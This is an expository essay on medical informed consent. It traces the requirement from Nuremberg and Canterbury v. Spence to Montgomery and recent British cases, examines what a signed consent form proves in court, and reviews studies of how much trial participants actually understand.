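# Informed consent in medicine: the signed form and the communicative transaction

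## What informed consent is and where the requirement came from

Informed consent is permission for a medical treatment or research study, given without pressure by a patient or volunteer who knows what it involves. In much of the world, doctors and researchers must obtain consent before they intervene in the body of an adult who is able to decide. Hospitals usually record it on a signed form, and people on the wards often talk as if the form were the consent.

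Valid consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a patient's knee without the patient's agreement wrongs the patient, but may make the same cut once the patient has agreed. The patient is the consent-giver, and the surgeon or hospital relying on the permission is the consent-receiver. Consent always concerns a particular act. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description." A man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam has not thereby permitted the same touch for some other purpose.

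Doctors must respect a patient's refusal partly to protect the patient's health, since patients usually know their own interests, and care about them, more than their doctors do. But that does not explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion that would save her life. For cases like hers, bioethicists since the 1970s have mostly appealed to autonomy, a person's rule over her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for that answer too. If a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, his refusal is hardly autonomous, but doctors still may not force the operation on him. The conditions for a valid refusal seem much weaker than those for valid consent, so the puzzles about understanding arise mainly when a patient agrees. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who in 2007 described consent as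 an act of communication, instead base the requirement on the wrongs it guards against, such as deceit and coercion.

### The five elements

Writers on medicine and law commonly break informed consent into five elements:

- capacity, the ability to understand and decide about the treatment in question
- disclosure, which is what the consent-receiver tells the consent-giver about the intervention, its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives
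- understanding, which is what the consent-giver grasps of the intervention, whatever the doctor disclosed
- voluntariness, or freedom from coercion and manipulation
- the act of consenting, in which the person gives permission

A signature records only that someone gave permission. A patient can sign while still groggy from sedation, after her doctor has left out the main risk, after taking "one percent" to mean "never," or after her family has told her she has no choice. The four forms would look alike in the file. A form may include a printed statement that the patient has understood everything, but she can sign below it without having read it.

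Many doctors have thought of consent mainly as something they do themselves. In *Informed Consent* (1995), the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and Ruth Faden report a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's giving permission, consenting or agreeing to treatment, and most seemed to have in mind an explanation by the doctor. They also report, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), that one of the public's most popular answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever he sees fit, and that 21 percent of the public did not understand the term at all. Health professionals sometimes spoke of "consenting the patient" to mean getting a signature.

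Faden and Beauchamp also warn against turning the five elements into a definition. A physician who already knows a procedure well could give well-informed consent to it without being told anything. Disclosure matters because most patients lack that knowledge. They argue that disclosure heads so many lists because the lists grew out of medical convention and malpractice law, and a court can establish what a doctor disclosed far more easily than what a patient understood.

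### From Nuremberg to *Salgo*

For most of the history of medicine, doctors thought their duty was to help patients and protect them from harm, and to inform them only when doing so served those ends. One Hippocratic text advised the physician to "conceal most things from the patient." Beauchamp, in *Informed Consent: Its History, Meaning, and Present Challenges* (2011), dates the term "informed consent" to the 1950s and serious discussion of its meaning to around 1972. These dates fit the English term better than the idea, since Lytvynenko (2021) found that French courts were already using "free and informed consent" and a doctor's "duty to warn" before the first American case.

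The Nuremberg Code (1947) came out of *United States v. Karl Brandt*, the trial of physicians and officials who had taken part in experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first of its ten requirements is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential." The judges specified that the subject must have legal capacity, free power of choice, and "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to reach an enlightened decision, so someone must tell the subject about the experiment beforehand. This requirement contains all five elements of informed consent. But the Code covered only experiments, and a surgeon treating a patient could regard it as irrelevant to his work.

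LSU Law's *Informed Consent* gives 1957 as the usual starting date for litigation over informed consent to ordinary treatment. Martin Salgo, 55, who had cramping legs and badly diseased arteries, had entered Stanford's hospital for an aortography, in which doctors inject a contrast medium into the main artery and take X-rays. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralyzed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), the California Court of Appeal wrote that a doctor is liable if he withholds facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent." In the same passage, it allowed doctors some discretion in discussing risks, since a frightened patient might refuse an operation that carried little danger, but required that discretion to be "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to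 an informed consent." The court did not explain how a doctor could hold back and still disclose fully. It overturned Salgo's award of $213,355 because of faulty jury instructions about negligence, and discussed disclosure only as guidance for the retrial.

### How much a doctor must disclose

*Salgo* did not specify how much a doctor must disclose. Three standards are now in use. The professional standard requires a doctor to disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in the same circumstances. The reasonable-patient standard requires disclosure of what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant for the decision. The individual standard requires disclosure of what this particular patient would find significant. *Full Disclosure*, an army medical training text, gives the example of a concert pianist, who might want to know about a slight risk to the fingers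 that most people would disregard.

The professional standard came first. *Professional Practice Standard of Disclosure*, from the same training material, traces it to *Natanson v. Kline*, a 1960 Kansas case about a woman injured by cobalt radiation after a mastectomy. The main challenge to it came in the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist, went to the neurosurgeon William Spence with back pain, and Spence recommended spinal surgery. Spence later estimated that about one percent of such operations could lead to paralysis, but he thought it bad practice to tell patients, because it might deter them from surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation." She signed a consent form at the hospital after the operation. The next day her son fell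 from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. It remained in dispute whether the surgery, the fall or his existing condition was to blame.

The judges rejected the professional standard. They doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosing risks, feared that a habit of saying nothing would be mistaken for one, and objected to letting the profession decide what patients get to know. They granted that the individual standard would be ideal for the patient, but a doctor cannot know what each patient will consider important, and it would be unreasonable to hold him liable for guessing wrong. So they chose the standard of a reasonable patient, with allowance for what the doctor knows or should know about the particular patient. Whether a risk must be disclosed does not depend on its probability alone. Among the earlier rulings the D.C. Circuit cited,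 one required disclosure of a 1 percent chance of hearing loss, while another did not hold the doctor liable over a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye.

According to USLegal, the states that still use the professional standard include New York, Missouri, Nebraska and New Hampshire. In Britain, the Supreme Court did not adopt a standard based on the patient's point of view until 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*.

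Although *Canterbury* put the patient's needs at the center, the duty it created concerns the doctor's conduct. The judges explained in a footnote that a doctor fulfills this duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. They thought only an exceptional patient would fail to get even a rough understanding from a plain explanation, but they offered no data for this empirical claim.

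The opinion also gave two accounts of the wrong. The judges accepted that uninformed consent gives a surgeon no authority to operate, which would make the operation a battery, an unlawful touching. But Canterbury had sued too late for battery, and his negligence claim went forward instead. Only a battery claim bears directly on whether consent was valid, because the patient complains that she never gave permission for the operation. In a negligence claim, she complains that her doctor explained it carelessly.

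American research ethics took a stricter line on understanding than *Canterbury*, which requires only that a doctor make a reasonable effort to explain. The *Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission that Congress had created in 1974, based informed consent on respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission thought the professional standard inadequate for research, which takes place where the profession has no common understanding yet. The reasonable-patient standard also seemed too weak, because a volunteer who takes on risks that her own care does not require may want to know more than a patient would. The commission suggested a standard of "the reasonable volunteer." It also made investigators responsible for checking that subjects have understood, if necessary with an oral or written test, and held that this obligation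 grows with the risk.

### Autonomous authorization and effective consent

By the 1980s, people were using "informed consent" both for something a patient does and for a procedure that a hospital completes. Faden and Beauchamp gave the two uses separate names. A patient gives autonomous authorization when she authorizes a professional to go ahead and does so intentionally, with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others. Effective consent is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution or a legal system.

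A patient can go along with a plan without authorizing it, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. On their account, a person who authorizes something uses her own authority to give someone else the right to act, and she takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. She also has to know that she is doing this. A patient who signs because the nurse has handed her a pen and the doctor is waiting may not have authorized anything, in which case her signature doesn't even document authorization, the one element it seemed to secure.

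A patient can autonomously authorize a procedure without giving legally effective consent. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old identical twins. Martie, who was born with one kidney, is badly hurt in a car accident and needs a transplant. Carol has expected such a day for years, and she agrees to donate after talking it over with the transplant team and friends. She understands the decision and makes it freely, but her consent is not legally valid because the legal age for consenting to surgery in their state is twenty-one. Her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital for operating on their minor daughter without authorization.

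The reverse also happens, and Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute that is still in force in amended form. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Informed consent to health care treatment or procedure*, courts presume a signed consent valid if the provider followed the practice of the profession and the information would have given a reasonable person a general understanding. To overturn that presumption, a patient must prove fraud, deception or misrepresentation of a material fact. Proof that she understood nothing would not be enough. The statute also protects the provider if a reasonable person, properly advised, would have had the treatment anyway.

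Faden and Beauchamp do not conclude that such rules are illegitimate. Hospitals need procedures that staff can follow and courts can check, so some gap between the rules and the ideal is unavoidable. But they hold that the rules should be judged by the standard of autonomous authorization. Other things equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer that are not autonomous. A later article, *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation*, disputes how cleanly legally effective consent can be separated from autonomous authorization. If legally effective consent includes the claim that the patient decided autonomously, then a hospital that relies on the form also relies on that claim, which may be false.

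Consent that meets the rules is effective, but whether it is also valid is a moral question that the rules do not settle. A hypothetical patient, Ellen, is facing a knee operation. Her doctor tells her the facts about it but does not help her understand them, and she signs the consent form without reading it.

Ellen had the facts in front of her and signed the form without reading it. The failure seems partly hers, but her doctor could have helped her and did not. Does her signature make it permissible to cut into her knee? That depends on whether valid consent requires that she understood what she was agreeing to, or only that her doctor gave her a fair chance to.

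## What a signed consent form proves

If Ellen's knee operation leaves her worse off and she sues, the lawyers on both sides will want to see her consent form. By then several people will have relied on it, each for a different purpose.

Hospital staff draft the form long before Ellen arrives. A typical template has a space for the name of the operation, a list of common risks, and a printed statement of understanding above the signature line. At this stage the form shows only what the hospital thinks patients should hear, and hospitals can make mistakes even here. In *Michelle Parsons v Isle of Wight NHS Trust* (2023), a woman facing surgery for bowel cancer in 2018 received a 2012 leaflet on pain relief, although the hospital had issued a fuller version in 2017. The old leaflet listed the options but none of their risks. She never read it, and the doctor at her pre-anaesthetic assessment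 assumed that she had the new one.

The clinician's entries on the form give some evidence of what he had in mind, and perhaps of what he told the patient. The patient's signature shows that she had the paper in front of her and was apparently willing to have the operation named on it. Forms probably work best as a check in the operating theatre, where nurses and anaesthetists who took no part in the decision use them to confirm the correct patient, operation and side of the body.

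A properly signed form can mislead. *Nadia Whittaker reports on a case where the failure to extract...* (Whittaker, 2023) describes Miss Robinson, who had a long-standing phobia of dentists and signed a form for the removal of three teeth under general anaesthetic. Once she was asleep, the trainee surgeon found one molar in the upper left of her mouth where the X-ray had shown two. He realised that he had been looking at an old image when he took her consent. He left the remaining tooth in because he was unsure whether it should come out. She woke distressed, her phobia got worse, and she could not face further treatment although the tooth hurt.

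Her claim collapsed at trial, where the judge thought the surgeon had spared her a possible mistake. In a later appeal over her expert witness's costs, a High Court judge pointed out that if the surgeon had discovered the error while she was awake, she could have chosen between having only the lower teeth out and waiting for a further operation. The form accurately recorded her agreement, but she had agreed on the basis of the wrong X-ray.

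A court is the last to read the form, often years after it was signed, when the judge has to reconstruct a conversation that neither the doctor nor the patient remembers well.

### Battery and negligence

What a signed form can prove in court depends on the patient's complaint. A patient who sues for battery claims that she never consented to this kind of act. For instance, she may have agreed to an operation on her left knee, but the surgeon cut into the right. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, describes consent as a person's legal power to turn a surgeon's incision from a battery into a lawful act by communicating a decision. A patient claiming battery does not need to prove that the operation harmed her, or that she would have refused it if asked.

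A patient who sues for negligence accepts that she consented to the operation but claims that the doctor failed to tell her about a risk or an alternative. She usually must also prove that with proper advice she would have refused or postponed the operation, and that she suffered an injury as a result.

English courts require little for consent to defeat a battery claim. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), which concerned an injection for chronic pain that left a woman's leg numb, the High Court held that consent is real once the patient knows in broad terms the nature of the procedure. A doctor's failure to disclose the risks is a matter for negligence. So a signed form that names the right operation is strong evidence against battery, but it is not conclusive. The judge thought that if a patient signed a printed statement that the doctor had explained the operation, when he had explained nothing,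 her consent would exist "in form only, not in reality."

A signature also has no effect if the person lacked the capacity to decide. Wells cites the official code of practice for English mental health law, under which such a person cannot consent to treatment even if she cooperates with it or seeks it. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court took a looser view of consent to confinement in care, under which an adult who lacks the capacity to decide about her care arrangements may now count as consenting to them if she shows that she is content. Wells thinks the court was wrong to treat a mood as a decision.

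In a negligence case, the signature protects the doctor less. If the form lists the risk that later materialised, it is evidence that the patient had a chance to read about it, and it supports the doctor's testimony that he discussed it. It doesn't show whether he explained the risk in a way she could follow, or whether he mentioned alternatives that the form leaves out.

Judges sometimes blur battery and negligence when they discuss consent. In *Anne Edith Powell v University Hospitals Sussex NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), the High Court heard the case of a woman who lost a leg after an infection in her replaced knee. The judge wrote that taking consent is not "a box-ticking exercise" and quoted an earlier House of Lords remark that surgery without informed consent "is unlawful." Taken literally, that remark would make every serious failure of disclosure a battery. But Powell had sued for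 negligence, so she had to prove that with proper advice she would have chosen a different procedure. A doctor can therefore be liable in negligence for an operation that was not a battery, but not if better information would have left the patient's decision unchanged, even if he informed her badly.

### *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*

The leading British ruling on disclosure is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a molecular biology graduate, was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders get stuck.

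Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Montgomery told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that the chance of a serious injury to the baby was very small, and that if she raised the subject, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section," which she thought was not in the mothers' interests. During the delivery the baby's shoulders got stuck, and McLellan took twelve minutes to free him. The lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy, and the nerves to one arm tore. A planned caesarean would have spared him both injuries.

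The Scottish courts had ruled against Montgomery, and much of their disagreement with the Supreme Court was about which event counted as "the risk." The Scottish courts looked at the risk of a grave injury to the baby, which was well under 1 percent. The Supreme Court looked at the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which is an emergency for the mother too. Doctors may have to push the baby's head back inside her or cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis.

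The Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The test is close to the one in *Canterbury*, and neither depends on percentages alone. The duty has exceptions for emergencies, for information that would seriously damage the patient's health, and for patients who make clear that they would rather not discuss the risks.

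Paragraph 90 of the judgment describes the doctor's duty to inform as a dialogue meant to help the patient understand her condition and options, which works only if the information is comprehensible. A doctor does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding" her with technical details she cannot understand, "let alone by routinely demanding her signature on a consent form." Montgomery's case did not depend on a form, so the remark about forms was an aside, but later judges have often quoted it.

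Like *Canterbury*, the ruling does not make understanding a condition of valid consent, since the legal duty is only to take reasonable care. Lady Hale, who agreed with the other judges, endorsed the view that the issue in negligence law is whether the doctor told the patient enough to protect her right to decide, not whether she had enough information for her consent to be valid.

### Forms and leaflets in later British cases

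Since 2023, British judges have mostly treated a signed form as one piece of evidence among several. It has helped doctors when it matched other records.

A signed form did not help the dentist in *Winterbotham v Shahrak* (2024), a case that *Extracting Informed Consent* (Leitch, 2024) reports. He took out a wisdom tooth with reasonable skill, but the patient suffered damage to the lingual nerve, which supplies the tongue. The form she had signed listed nerve damage. The judge held that the dentist should have taken her through the form, with "a meaningful opportunity to ask questions," and told her about coronectomy, in which a dentist removes the crown of the tooth and leaves the root, without the risk to the nerve. The form's wording even helped her case. Because it grouped injuries to two different nerves as "nerve damage," the judge saw no room to argue about which of them would have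 changed her mind.

The High Court case *HQA v Newcastle-upon-Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2025) concerned a 25-year-old mother of three who needed open-heart surgery. In April 2022 a registrar put her risk of death at around 20 percent, which shocked her, and she signed a form recording that figure. The hospital then cancelled the operation for lack of intensive care beds. On the morning of the rescheduled operation, she saw the operating surgeon and signed a second form, which gave the risk as 5 to 10 percent. The surgeon tore up the first form and later said he did so to avoid confusion. While opening her chest he accidentally cut her aorta, and the blood loss left her with a serious brain injury.

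The patient could not testify about what the surgeon had told her, and the form did not record how long he had spent with her. The judge worked that out from her text messages. At 9:14 she was texting her mother, still afraid of a second cancellation, and at 9:17 she wrote that the surgeons had just come in and the operation was going ahead. So the surgeon may have spent only three minutes explaining the operation and getting her signature. The judge accepted the risk figure on the second form, since both experts had calculated a risk of 6 to 9 percent, but he found two breaches of duty. The hospital should have arranged for her to see the surgeon before the day of the operation. The surgeon should also have told her that he could expose blood vessels in her groin beforehand, to connect her faster to a heart-lung machine in an emergency. She would probably still have had the operation that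 day, but with that precaution.

The surgeon in the High Court's *Julia Tosh v Vivek Gupta* (2025) fared better. After an operation for haemorrhoids, Tosh developed anal stenosis, a narrowing that affects fewer than 1 percent of patients and left her with lasting bowel problems. She said he had not warned her. He had little memory of her, but he had written "anal stenosis" on the consent form by hand, and his clinic letter recorded a warning about "all the usual risks." She admitted reading a leaflet that described the complication. In a two-page letter she wrote after the surgery, she did not complain of a lack of warning. The judge found that the consultation, the leaflet and the consent process on the day together met the duty.

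A badly completed consent form does not prove that the conversation was poor. In Powell's case, the surgeon accepted that the important parts of one form were illegible and that she would not have understood them without an explanation. The High Court still found that he had told her he might remove her knee implant during the operation. The judge thought it implausible that she had not known beforehand that she might wake up without the implant.

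In *Michelle Parsons v Isle of Wight NHS Trust*, the hospital took consent for anaesthetic procedures orally, and the anaesthetist left the page for recording it blank. She had noted the risks of an epidural elsewhere on the sheet, including a 1 in 30,000 chance of permanent nerve damage, so the judge accepted that she had explained them to Parsons. But he did not accept that she had offered morphine as an alternative, because the box for it was empty and no other record supported her account.

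A ticked box is also only as informative to a court as the words beside it. The law firm Bevan Brittan's report *all eyes on consent laser focus on materiality* concerns an eye surgeon who relied on a checklist of the risks he had discussed. The parties disagreed about whether describing dry eyes as a symptom was enough, or whether he should have warned specifically of "severe permanent dry eyes" that would be difficult to treat.

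### American statutes that presume consent

American courts have drawn a similar line between agreeing to an operation and knowing its risks. In *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), Norma Jo Scott had signed a routine consent form before a hysterectomy for fibroids. Afterwards urine leaked through an opening between her bladder and her vagina, and she needed three more operations. She said that her surgeon had never told her of this risk. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that treatment without any consent is a battery, while a doctor who has consent but fails to disclose material risks may be liable for negligence. The surgeon could use Scott's form to rebut a claim of battery but not one of negligence. To win a negligence claim, a patient also had to show that she would have refused the treatment if she had been told of the risks. The jury had found for the surgeon, and the court let the verdict stand.

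Some state legislatures give signatures more weight than this. North Carolina's statute, for example, creates a presumption that a signed consent is valid. Florida's creates a similar presumption under much the same conditions, and the signature counts only if the patient was mentally and physically competent to consent.

In Texas, a state panel of six doctors and three lawyers decides which procedures require disclosure and which risks doctors must disclose. If the form lists those risks, and the patient and a witness sign it, the court presumes that the doctor met the duty of disclosure. If the doctor fails to make the required disclosure, the court generally presumes that the doctor breached that duty. In *Earle v. Ratliff* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court said that a patient who wants to overcome the presumption in the doctor's favor must show that the form is invalid, for instance because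 someone forged her signature or she lacked the capacity to sign. On that reading, her testimony that she had not understood what she signed would not be enough.

English patients carry the burden of proof too, so the systems differ mainly in what a court does with a complete form when there is little other evidence. An English judge can ask how long the meeting lasted and how clearly the doctor explained things. A Texas court starts by presuming that a complete form reflects a complete disclosure. This presumption makes lawsuits more predictable and protects a careful doctor whose patient has forgotten the conversation, but it equally protects a doctor who handed over the form without a word. A legislature's choice of what courts will presume doesn't affect whether the patient knew what she was permitting. Florida's "valid consent" is what Faden and Beauchamp would call effective consent.

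### Consent and documentation in research

The Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs most government-funded research on people in the United States, has separate sections on obtaining consent (45 CFR 46.116) and documenting it (46.117). Section 46.116 requires investigators to give people enough opportunity to discuss and consider whether to take part, in language they can understand and with as little pressure as possible. The explanation must begin with a concise presentation of the "key information" that would help someone see why they might or might not want to join. It may not include wording by which people appear to give up their legal rights. Section 46.117 requires a written form that an ethics board approves and the participant signs, and the participant must be given a copy.

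An ethics board can waive the signature while still requiring consent. It can do this when the signed form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. In a study of illegal drug use, for example, a file of signed forms would put participants at risk without making their permission more genuine. The board can also waive signatures for some minimal-risk research, including research in communities where people do not normally sign forms. An investigator who collects every signature but gives people no time to think has still violated the consent requirement.

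The key-information requirement has applied since 2019. In March 2024, the Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections issued draft guidance on how to meet it. The main international standard for drug trials, ICH E6(R3), became final in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July, and the FDA published it in September. The standard describes consent as a process that can use images, video and interactive materials, but it still calls for a signed and dated form, on paper or electronic.

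### The case for forms

Forms have advantages over memory. Powell conceded at trial that after nine years she could not remember what her surgeon had told her on which occasion. Parsons remembered one of her female doctors as a man. Her anaesthetist first wrote down her version of their conversation four years later, and the judge thought that guilt and embarrassment had shaped it. A note written on the day would have been better evidence than either woman's testimony.

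A form can also improve the conversation itself. The page that Parsons's anaesthetist left blank had separate spaces for the epidural, headache, failure of the technique and the morphine alternative. If she had worked through them with her patient, she could hardly have failed to mention the morphine. The UK Supreme Court defended the legal duty to disclose on similar grounds, saying that the duty makes doctors who are hurried or poor at communicating pause and have the discussion.

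Asking for a signature can also show the patient that there is a decision to make. Someone whose doctors have sent her from a scan to a clinic to a ward may not have noticed any point at which she chose surgery. A dated form also gives her a record she can hold the hospital to, which is why the torn-up form troubled the judge in the Newcastle heart case. If the registrar had forgotten his estimate, or the hospital had been unable to get a statement from him, the High Court might never have learned that someone had told the patient her risk of death was 20 percent.

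These benefits depend on how doctors use the form, and patients often describe a different experience. Convie, Carson and colleagues (2020), in *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, reviewed 16 interview and observation studies from 1996 to 2016, covering 367 patients and 74 clinicians. Some patients thought that doctors used the form "to cover themselves." One remembered it "being shoved under my nose" before she went down to surgery. Another felt that it gave her power, saying "It's only when the consent form comes that you have got the choice." These three remarks come from a single study of 25 women at one British hospital, so they show different ways patients can see the form, but not how common each view is.

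The last remark supports the idea that asking for a signature tells patients they have a decision to make. But a patient who gets the form just before surgery learns that she has a choice when it is hardest to exercise. Some women in the review signed despite having reservations or not wanting the operation at all. One of them felt that a patient changing her mind would be "the last thing they need," because it would disrupt everyone's plans. Other patients didn't ask their questions because people were waiting outside.

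Clinicians found some of the box-ticking bothersome but thought it unavoidable. They and their patients said the law required clinicians to give information even to people who said they did not want it. *Montgomery* does not require this, since it lets a patient decline to discuss the risks.

Many patients had made up their minds before they met the surgeon, often because another doctor had told them what was wrong. In some of the studies, trust in the doctor seemed to matter more to patients' decisions than the information they received. Convie and colleagues also found that some patients had agreed to treatment without understanding it, though interviews like these cannot show how often that happens.

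## How much patients understand, and how far it can be improved

The judges in *Canterbury* offered no data on how many patients understand a plain explanation. Researchers have since asked thousands of people, most of them volunteers in clinical trials, what they had agreed to. On average, half to three quarters of the volunteers understand any given fact about their trial. Two large experiments, one with shorter forms and one in which patients repeated back what they had heard, raised scores by about three points or not at all.

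### Ways of testing understanding

Suppose a woman with arthritis joins a trial that compares a new drug with a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. A computer assigns each volunteer to one or the other at random. A researcher can check in several ways whether she has grasped this:

- recall: "How do the researchers decide who gets the new drug?"
- recognition: "True or false: a computer decides by chance."
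- multiple choice: she picks from a list that includes chance, her doctor's judgment and her own preference
- explanation: she describes the procedure in her own words
- application: "Your arthritis is worse than most people's. Are you more likely to get the new drug?"

She could pass some of these tests and fail others. A recall question is hard for someone who has forgotten the details, while a true-or-false question rewards guessing. If 60 out of 100 volunteers know a fact and the other 40 guess, about 20 of the guessers will be right, so about 80 percent will appear to have understood. With four answers to choose from, the figure would be about 70 percent. The application question is harder in another way, because she may remember the word "random" without having worked out that the state of her joints makes no difference.

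Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies and found that participants who had to answer open questions were less likely to show that they understood the study's purpose, that joining was voluntary, or that they could leave. Overall, 67 percent of participants understood the risks and side effects, but only 55 percent could name a risk. The gap was much wider in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, where participants got about 90 percent of the factual questions right, but only about 35 percent of participants could answer a question that required an inference. Because there was only one such question, the 35 percent may partly reflect its wording.

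Some researchers ask people whether they understood. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* (Bossert and Strech, 2017) calls this subjective understanding and distinguishes it from objective understanding, which is measured with a test. The two can differ widely. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. About half rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high when the researchers tested them.

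Patients' reports that they understood can also be accurate and still mislead. Patil, Chawathey and Malim (2023), in *Adequacy of Informed Consent in Elective Surgical Procedures*, surveyed 221 surgical patients at a hospital in Navi Mumbai, India. While 94 percent said they had understood the information, only 41 percent said that anyone had told them about possible complications, and only two of the 221 consent forms described any risks. The patients may well have understood the little that staff seem to have told them. Only 11 percent said that the consent process had influenced their decision to have surgery. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign of autonomy, but it would also fit patients who had decided before they received a form.

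It also matters when patients are tested. In the studies Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, some researchers tested people within an hour of the consent process and others waited up to five years. Bossert and Strech point out that a person must understand a fact before she can know it, and know it before she can remember it. So a patient who cannot name a risk two years after surgery may still have understood it when she signed. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk, but the delay made no clear difference for most other facts.

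The quality of the tests varies as well. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found only three instruments with strong evidence of reliability and validity. Even that evidence was narrow, since researchers had validated one instrument mainly among people with low literacy in a single country, and another on simulated consent conversations with volunteer actors. The most popular questionnaire, the Quality of Informed Consent, had weaker evidence. Only twelve of the studies tested people before they consented, when someone could still correct a misunderstanding.

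### What trial participants understand

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska started with 4,263 records and kept 14 studies. They excluded interview studies and studies that only asked people how well informed they felt, and they required the questionnaire to be available.

Participants were most likely to understand that they were free to withdraw. The share who understood this ranged from 63 percent, among 30 American rheumatology patients, to 100 percent, in an Italian neurology study whose participants could look up the answers in the consent form. But only 44 percent of participants in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali knew the consequences of withdrawing, and one in ten of the American rheumatology patients thought that their own doctor would mind if they dropped out.

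The share of participants who understood randomization ranged from 10 percent in the Argentine study to 96 percent in one group of American volunteers for an HIV vaccine trial. For placebos, the range was from 13 percent of eye patients in a Canadian study to 87 percent of the American rheumatology patients. Only half of those rheumatology patients understood randomization, so some knew what a placebo was but not how patients are assigned to receive one.

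Measured understanding of risks varied the most. Only 7 percent of the Malian vaccine volunteers understood the side effects, while 87 to 94 percent of participants in a tuberculosis trial in Botswana understood the risks. The format of the questions probably accounts for part of this difference. The researchers in Botswana used true-or-false questions, as did those who tested the HIV vaccine volunteers.

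The table sets these ranges beside the pooled estimates of Tam and colleagues, who covered many more studies and included interviews.

| What participants had to understand | Lowest and highest figures in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska | Pooled share in Tam and colleagues (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to withdraw | 63–100% | 75.8% (70.6–80.3) |
| Risks and side effects | 7–100% | 67.0% (57.4–75.4) |
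| Placebo | 13–87% | 53.3% (38.4–67.6) |
| Randomization | 10–96% | 52.1% (41.3–62.7) |

The intervals describe only the uncertainty about the average. Results vary far more between studies, so a hospital could not use the pooled figure of 52 percent to predict how many of its own volunteers will understand randomization.

Both reviews rank the facts in roughly the same order, but Pietrzykowski and Smilowska draw the gloomier conclusion that only "a small minority" of patients understood placebos, randomization and risks. Their own table does not support so strong a claim, since at least half of the participants in several of the studies understood randomization. Their discussion also presents two of Tam and colleagues' pooled percentages as results of their own review, so the table is more reliable than the discussion.

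Understanding varies with education and setting. In the Malian vaccine trial, 85 percent of urban participants understood that joining was voluntary, compared with 21 percent of rural ones. Tam and colleagues found that people with less schooling were less likely to understand randomization, placebos and their freedom to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. People with poor literacy can still understand what they are agreeing to. In another malaria vaccine study, 84 percent of the Malian parents gave a fingerprint instead of a signature, but the parents and a group of American volunteers scored between 93 and 98 percent on the freedom to withdraw. The researchers had designed the questionnaire to teach participants rather than to collect data, which may help explain the high scores.

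Tam and colleagues found no improvement over thirty years in understanding of any of the facts they examined. They suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, that trials have become more complicated, or that investigators have not tried hard enough. They also concede that their analysis may have been too weak to detect a change. *PLOS ONE* published an updated meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues in 2024 but retracted it the following year (*Retraction*, 2025), so its figures cannot show whether understanding has improved since.

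Most of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part in research. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that ordinary patients understand even less, because research staff probably explain things more thoroughly. That is plausible, but they have no direct comparison, and ordinary surgical patients do not have to understand placebos or randomization, which trial volunteers find hardest.

### How many patients understand everything

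If 100 patients sign a consent form for a trial and their understanding matches the pooled estimates in the table, about 76 understand that they may withdraw, 67 understand the risks, 53 understand the placebo and 52 understand randomization. How many understand all four?

The answer is at most 52, because nobody can understand all four facts without understanding randomization. It is exactly 52 if everyone who understands randomization also understands the other three.

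It could also be that none of the 100 patients understands all four points. Of the 100, 24 do not understand withdrawal, 33 the risks, 47 the placebo and 48 randomization. That makes 152 failures, enough to give every patient at least one. In general, the smallest possible number who understand all four is the sum of the numbers who understand each point, minus 300, or zero if the result is negative. Here the sum is 248, so the minimum is zero.

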